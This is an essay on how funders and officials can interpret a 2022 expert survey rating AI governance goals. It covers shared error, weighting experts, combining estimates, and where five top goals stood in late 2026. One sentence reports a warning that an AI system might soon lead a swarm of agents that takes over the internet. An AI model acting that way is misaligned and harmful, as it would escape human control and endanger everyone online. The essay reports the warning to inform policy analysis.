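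A shared assumption can affect several goals at once. Monitoring large computing clusters and adding security features to chips both look more valuable if dangerous AI needs many specialised chips. If developers found a way to train such systems on ordinary hardware, these and most other goals involving chips would turn out to be overrated. The popularity of several hardware goals in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated successes would be.

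Comparing goals removes some shared errors. If respondents are too optimistic about everything that Open Philanthropy might fund, they will overrate any two such goals, but the difference between their ratings may still be about right. Any error in the assumption about chips would largely cancel in a comparison between two hardware goals, but not between a hardware goal and a diplomatic one.

### Weighting respondents by their record

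Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for giving more weight to people whose judgement has proved accurate, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Researchers have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers write perhaps ten test questions about the same subject. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
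2. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.
3. The researchers score each expert on calibration, which means whether the true values fall inside the ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow the ranges are.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight on the questions that matter. Someone with very poor calibration may get no weight at all.

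When well-calibrated experts give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer, they should miss about one question in ten. Many people who follow AI closely would miss far more. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for such ranges. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

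Weighting respondents by their scores on test questions is hard to do for intermediate goals because nobody has suitable questions. The ideal question would be how much an earlier programme reduced existential risk, but nobody knows the answer. Researchers could ask about AI benchmarks instead, but that would give the most weight to people who are good at predicting benchmark scores, and the 2022 tournament produced no evidence that such people have better opinions about long-term risks. Weighting also does not correct an error that all the best scorers share, and it may make the problem worse by giving a few people most of the weight.

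Researchers could test how well respondents judge feasibility, which is one part of a rating. They could ask respondents for ten forecasts about the next year, such as whether a chip-tracking bill will become law or whether a particular company will give outside auditors early access to a model. Respondents who forecast accurately would deserve somewhat more weight on whether money can achieve a goal, but not on whether achieving it would make the world safer.

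The same forecasts could provide a rough check for shared error. If respondents' mistakes were independent, some would overestimate how many of the ten things would happen and others would underestimate it. If nine in ten respondents overestimated it, they would probably be too optimistic about similar goals too, and a funder could lower its expectations for those goals.

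## Using the ratings to make a decision

The ratings can help someone who has to award a grant, draft a rule or choose a job this year decide which goals to look at first and what to find out before acting, even though the specialists' judgement hasn't been tested and may never be.

### Sorting the goals

A reader needs the mean rating, the standard deviation and the average robustness for each goal. The table shows four combinations of these numbers and the question to ask about each. The numbers are invented and use a robustness scale from 1 to 5.

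| Pattern | Mean | Standard deviation | Robustness | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and agreed | +1.6 | 1.0 | 4 | How could someone achieve this? |
| Divided | +0.4 | 2.0 | 4 | What exactly do the two sides disagree about? |
| Unsure | +0.6 | 1.1 | 2 | What would people need to know? |
| Low | −1.0 | 1.1 | 4 | What are people worried about? |

When a goal is popular and respondents are sure of their ratings, more debate about whether to pursue it is probably a waste of time. The next step is to find a good project. Aird pointed out on Hear This Idea that someone could work on cybersecurity through policy, public advocacy or technical research, and a high rating for the goal doesn't show which of these is best. A funder could invite proposals and ask a few of the goal's supporters which project they had in mind.

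If respondents are divided but confident, the funder could ask people at both ends of the scale what they would have to learn to change their rating by two points. Both sides may name the same thing, such as whether China would respond to export controls by making its own chips, and research on that question might settle the dispute. But if they agree about the consequences and favour different theories of victory, more research on the policy won't resolve their disagreement. A funder who has already chosen a theory could then look at the ratings from people who share it, if the authors published individual answers.

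When nobody is sure whether a goal would help or do harm, it may deserve research before a large grant. If a programme has an even chance of doing 40 units of good or 20 units of harm, funding it without further research is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 units on average. If a study revealed the outcome in advance, the funder could go ahead only in the good case, which is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 units on average. The study is therefore worth up to 10 units.

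Advocating for a policy can be a way to research it. Aird said that pushing an early version can show whether officials would ever consider the policy, and that there's no point in studying how good it is if they wouldn't. This approach suits only proposals that someone can withdraw without lasting damage.

Anyone already pursuing a low-rated goal should pause to find out why respondents rated it low. If they think the work is useless, the main risk of ignoring them is wasted effort. If they think it's harmful, going ahead could also hurt other people, so it requires a better reason than confidence in one's own judgement, such as knowing an important fact that the respondents didn't.

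Few goals will fit neatly into one row. Respondents can be both divided and unsure about a goal, and with a margin of error of about ±0.25, a mean rating of +0.9 isn't very different from one of +1.1.

### Applying one funder's ratings to other decisions

The 2022 respondents judged what would happen if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal with its usual care. A less careful organisation could do harm with the same money. For example, a careful campaign to inform AI company staff about the risks might have a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm. On average, it would do 5 units of good. A clumsy campaign with a 40% chance of the same good and a 50% chance of the same harm would do 1 unit of harm on average.

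The ratings are even harder to apply to a government. Respondents favoured more public spending on security features in AI chips, but they were judging advocacy for it as a use of the foundation's money. If $5 million a year of advocacy persuaded a government to spend $200 million a year, each dollar from the foundation would lead to $40 of public spending, and respondents could reasonably be very excited. An official has to decide whether the features are worth the whole $200 million, which respondents were not asked.

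An official's mistakes may also last longer, since a foundation can end a grant but a law may stay in force for decades. Aird advised people to be most wary of actions that are hard to reverse. An official could therefore start with a pilot, or with a rule that expires unless legislators renew it. Officials can still use the survey as a list of proposals to ask their advisers about.

Aird advised people choosing work to narrow the list first, to perhaps the top 25 goals, and then choose by personal fit, meaning how well a job suits someone's skills and circumstances. He thought fit probably mattered more than the remaining differences between those goals. For example, if goal A is 20% more valuable than goal B for the same amount of good work, but someone would be three times as productive on B, their work on B would be 2.5 times as valuable (3 ÷ 1.2).

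Filtering has to come first because skill increases harm as well as benefit. Aird joked about someone choosing between a bill to increase government spending on AI capabilities and a bill to increase spending on AI safety based on which they would write better. If the capabilities spending is harmful, a skilled drafter would do more damage than an unskilled one.

Fit also depends on more than talent. Aird, who is partly British and partly Australian, thought he was poorly placed for a US national security job because getting citizenship would take so long. Some goals can also use extra people more easily than extra money, or the reverse, so a goal with a middling rating in 2022 could still need staff badly.

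People can't change direction as easily as funders can. Aird compared those who drop everything for the latest policy opening to children playing football at primary school, who all chase the ball and leave nobody in position. He wanted different people to become world-class in perhaps 50 different subjects, and noted that someone who stays in a job will be much better at it in four years. A funder might respond to new ratings every year, but someone in a suitable job can usually ignore a small drop in the rating of the goal they work on. Aird also thought students tended to overrate their expertise, so a new graduate has less reason to stay put.

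### Combining the ratings with one's own estimate

A reader who has studied a goal will have an opinion of their own, and may wonder how far to move towards the specialists' average. Suppose a grantmaker would rate a goal +0.5 and thinks this estimate has a standard deviation of 1.0, while the average of the 107 respondents is +1.5. A standard method is to weight each estimate by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so that the more precise one has more influence:

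combined rating = (own / *σ*ₒ² + survey / *σ*ₛ²) / (1 / *σ*ₒ² + 1 / *σ*ₛ²)

Here *σ*ₒ is the standard deviation of the grantmaker's error and *σ*ₛ is that of the survey average's error. If sampling were the only source of error in the survey average, *σ*ₛ would be about 0.126. The survey would then get about 63 times as much weight as the grantmaker's own view, which would barely affect the combined rating of about +1.48.

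But the specialists may share a mistake. If a correlation of 0.2 between their errors gives them a shared error of 0.65, *σ*ₛ rises to about 0.66. The survey now gets only about 2.3 times the weight of the grantmaker's view:

(0.5 + 2.28 × 1.5) / (1 + 2.28) ≈ +1.20

The rating drops by less than 0.3, but its standard deviation rises from 0.12 to 0.55, so the grantmaker should be much less sure of it. If the grantmaker funds only goals that deserve at least +1, the chance that this goal falls short rises from practically zero to about 36%.

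The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The grantmaker and the respondents are rating the same thing on the same scale, including who spends the money and how much.
- Both sets of errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.
- The grantmaker's standard deviation of 1.0 is honest. Someone who is overconfident will put too much weight on their own view.
- The grantmaker's errors are unrelated to the specialists'.

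The last assumption will often be wrong, because grantmakers and specialists read many of the same essays. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best combination would be about +1.36. This is closer to the survey average, because an opinion formed from the same sources adds little information. The standard deviation would be about 0.65, hardly lower than the survey's alone.

The size of the shared error is also a guess. If the correlation between respondents' errors were 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the grantmaker's errors were unrelated to theirs, the combined rating would be about +0.97, just below the bar. A grantmaker can try several values and see whether the decision changes. If it does, asking respondents for their reasons will help more than refining the calculation.

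### The case for reasoning back from the end

Some people think polling is the wrong way to look for goals. johnswentworth (2023) published a list of priorities, *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, on the forum LessWrong. When a reader asked about research into which intermediate goals to pursue, someone, apparently johnswentworth, replied that such research could be very valuable but "does not look like running a survey".

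According to the reply, researchers should instead start from the end they want, such as humanity surviving AI, and reason back to what would cause it. They should look for flaws in the resulting ideas, identify the main barriers and gather information about the available options. The main aim would be to find good goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. The reply did acknowledge that surveys can create common knowledge, meaning that people learn what others think and know that everyone else has learned it too.

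Working backward from a final goal produces an argument that others can check, whereas a mean rating of +1.5 doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Someone who starts from an international treaty might work back to the need to locate AI chips, and then to a rule that sellers must identify their buyers. A critic can challenge any of these steps, for example by asking whether a developer could spread the training over many small sites.

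*What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* also recommends looking for bottlenecks, which separate ratings can miss. For example, a treaty might work only if inspectors can find the chips, can check how people use them, and have the backing of governments willing to act. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the treaty has a 6.4% chance of working. Raising either of the first two probabilities by 0.1 increases that chance to 7.2%. Raising the third by the same amount increases it to 12.8%, which is eight times the gain. Respondents rating one goal at a time may each assume that someone else will deal with the hardest part.

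But the same post shows why one person's reasoning isn't enough. Its first proposal was to make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. johnswentworth expected a company whose safety tests raised an alarm to hold some meetings, retrain the model until the alarm stopped, and release it anyway. A company that had already lost expensive lawsuits would be more likely to cancel the release. Someone starting from nothing could have found this idea on Rethink Priorities' list, which had included greater liability a year earlier. Respondents had rated it in or near the top 15.

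Readers of *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* soon raised objections that the post had not dealt with. One commenter pointed out that carmakers don't pay when a drunk driver hits a tree. Another feared that companies would make safety decisions to avoid lawsuits, whether or not those decisions made anything safer. The author, johnswentworth, replied that liability isn't a ban, so a company whose products do more good than harm can pay the damages and still make money. He doesn't work in AI governance, and had posted partly in the hope that readers would correct mistakes. A survey with open questions can collect the same kind of correction from people who might never read the post.

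Careful people also start from different beliefs about the world. According to the reply, there is little reason to care how much computing power China has, because any effective legal approach would need China's agreement anyway. Many of the 2022 respondents favoured monitoring computing clusters around the world, which matters more to someone who thinks rules about chips can work. A funder who read only one of these views might not realise that the question is disputed.

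A funder can use a survey to find options they had missed, learn which goals might do harm, and see where specialists disagree. But the ratings only cover goals that someone has already proposed, and they don't show why respondents gave the scores they did. If most respondents haven't thought a goal through, its average rating mostly reflects guesses.

The two methods work best together. A team could reason backwards to draw up the list of goals, use a survey to find where specialists object, and then work through the few goals they disagree about most. The 2022 survey took roughly 320 hours of specialists' time, or eight working weeks for one person, and the team could spend a similar amount of time on this last step.

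### Where the top five goals stood in late 2026

The 2022 respondents answered before the collapse of FTX and the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so anyone using their ratings now should first check whether each goal has been achieved, has been overtaken by events, or is still open. If a goal has been achieved, more money may add little. If it has been overtaken, its original wording is now the wrong target.

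Monitoring the world's largest computing clusters is still an open goal. Governments are beginning to collect some of the information that inspectors would need, though mostly for other reasons. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives data centres 90 days to obtain a licence if they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

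Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import, but only for chips subject to US export controls. The ministry responsible did not yet have details of which customers were based in China. An analyst told The Jakarta Post that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements, and that companies that only rent out buildings and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

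The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an argument by the technology site Tom's Hardware that it is virtually impossible to work out from a building's power use alone how many AI chips it holds. The Malaysian minister hadn't said whether data center operators would have to give serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

Finland has drafted a national register for data centres that need at least 0.5 megawatts for their computing equipment. Operators would report each centre's location, intended use, energy demand, owners and anyone else who controls it, according to Mondaq's *Finland Proposes A New Data Centre Register* (2026). The list doesn't include the number of chips. In the United States, a bill before Congress would require annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband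 Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

These thresholds are much too high for some of the treaties that specialists have proposed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow the equivalent of only 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, but half a megawatt can run about 350 advanced chips, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The registers could still help an inspector decide where to look first.

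The goal of more government spending on security features in AI chips is now partly out of date. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track exported chips. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against the misuse and theft of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Paying researchers to test whether smugglers can fool the tracking might now be more useful than lobbying for public spending on location tracking, a goal that dates from 2022. The part of the goal that concerns stopping hackers from taking over the chips is still unmet.

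Passage isn't certain. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed a related measure from the annual defence bill. Support for tighter controls grew in November 2026, after an Nvidia customer was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how the scandal led Nvidia's chief executive to resign briefly and members of both parties to push for stricter rules.

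Of the five goals, concern inside the leading AI companies is the closest to being achieved, at least among their leaders. In July 2026 senior employees of several companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months an AI system might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

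Public statements don't show what most of the staff believe, and the July statement suggests that people can be convinced a technology is dangerous and still develop it quickly because they expect competitors to do so. A funder might therefore put less money into persuading executives and more into helping companies act on what they already believe.

Coordination between the companies is still an open question. They have gone further than in 2022 by publicly endorsing a slowdown. But six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and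 Google made illegal deal*).

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

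Aird suggested in 2023 that anyone who favoured coordination between companies might adopt the intermediate goal of ensuring that antitrust law didn't hinder it. That narrower goal looks more urgent after the lawsuit. An updated survey could include a question about it, and would need antitrust lawyers among its respondents.

The goal of making great-power conflict less likely also remains open, and progress on other goals may have made it harder to achieve. Amodei wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list and added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

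American chip policy has also moved in both directions. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of some advanced chips to mainland China, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A year later, Congress was preparing to restrict such sales. These events show that relations are unsettled, but trade disputes are a poor measure of the chance of war, so we can't tell from them whether the danger respondents had in mind has grown.

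### Why achieving a goal doesn't prove the rating right

Respondents who gave a goal a high rating in 2022 judged that Open Philanthropy's money would do good, but a goal can be achieved without that money. Amodei told CBS News that he hadn't fully appreciated what it would be like when progress became so fast, so his alarm in 2026 may be due more to progress in AI than to any campaign. The scandal at Nvidia may also have helped the Chip Security Act more than years of advocacy did.

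Success can be weak evidence that a grant made the difference. Suppose a chip-tracking law had a 70% chance of passing without a grant, and the grant raised this to 75%. If the law passes, the chance that the grant made the difference is only 5 ÷ 75, or about 7%. If it fails, the grant may still have been a good bet, because the law had a 25% chance of failing even with the money.

Achieving the goal may also fail to reduce the risk. Executives who believe AI is extremely dangerous might slow down, or they might race to build it before someone less responsible does. Chip tracking might help inspectors enforce a treaty, or it might lead China to develop chips that nobody outside the country can track. Even after a goal is achieved, someone still has to find out which effect it had.

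Funders can make a programme's results easier to check by writing down what they expect before they fund it. If a programme aims to raise concern inside AI companies, its funder might predict that at least two companies will delay a release for safety reasons within two years. If executives become more worried but no company delays a release, the funder will have learned that concern alone was not enough to cause delays. The prediction would test one step in the argument for funding the programme again, though it wouldn't settle how much the programme reduced existential risk.
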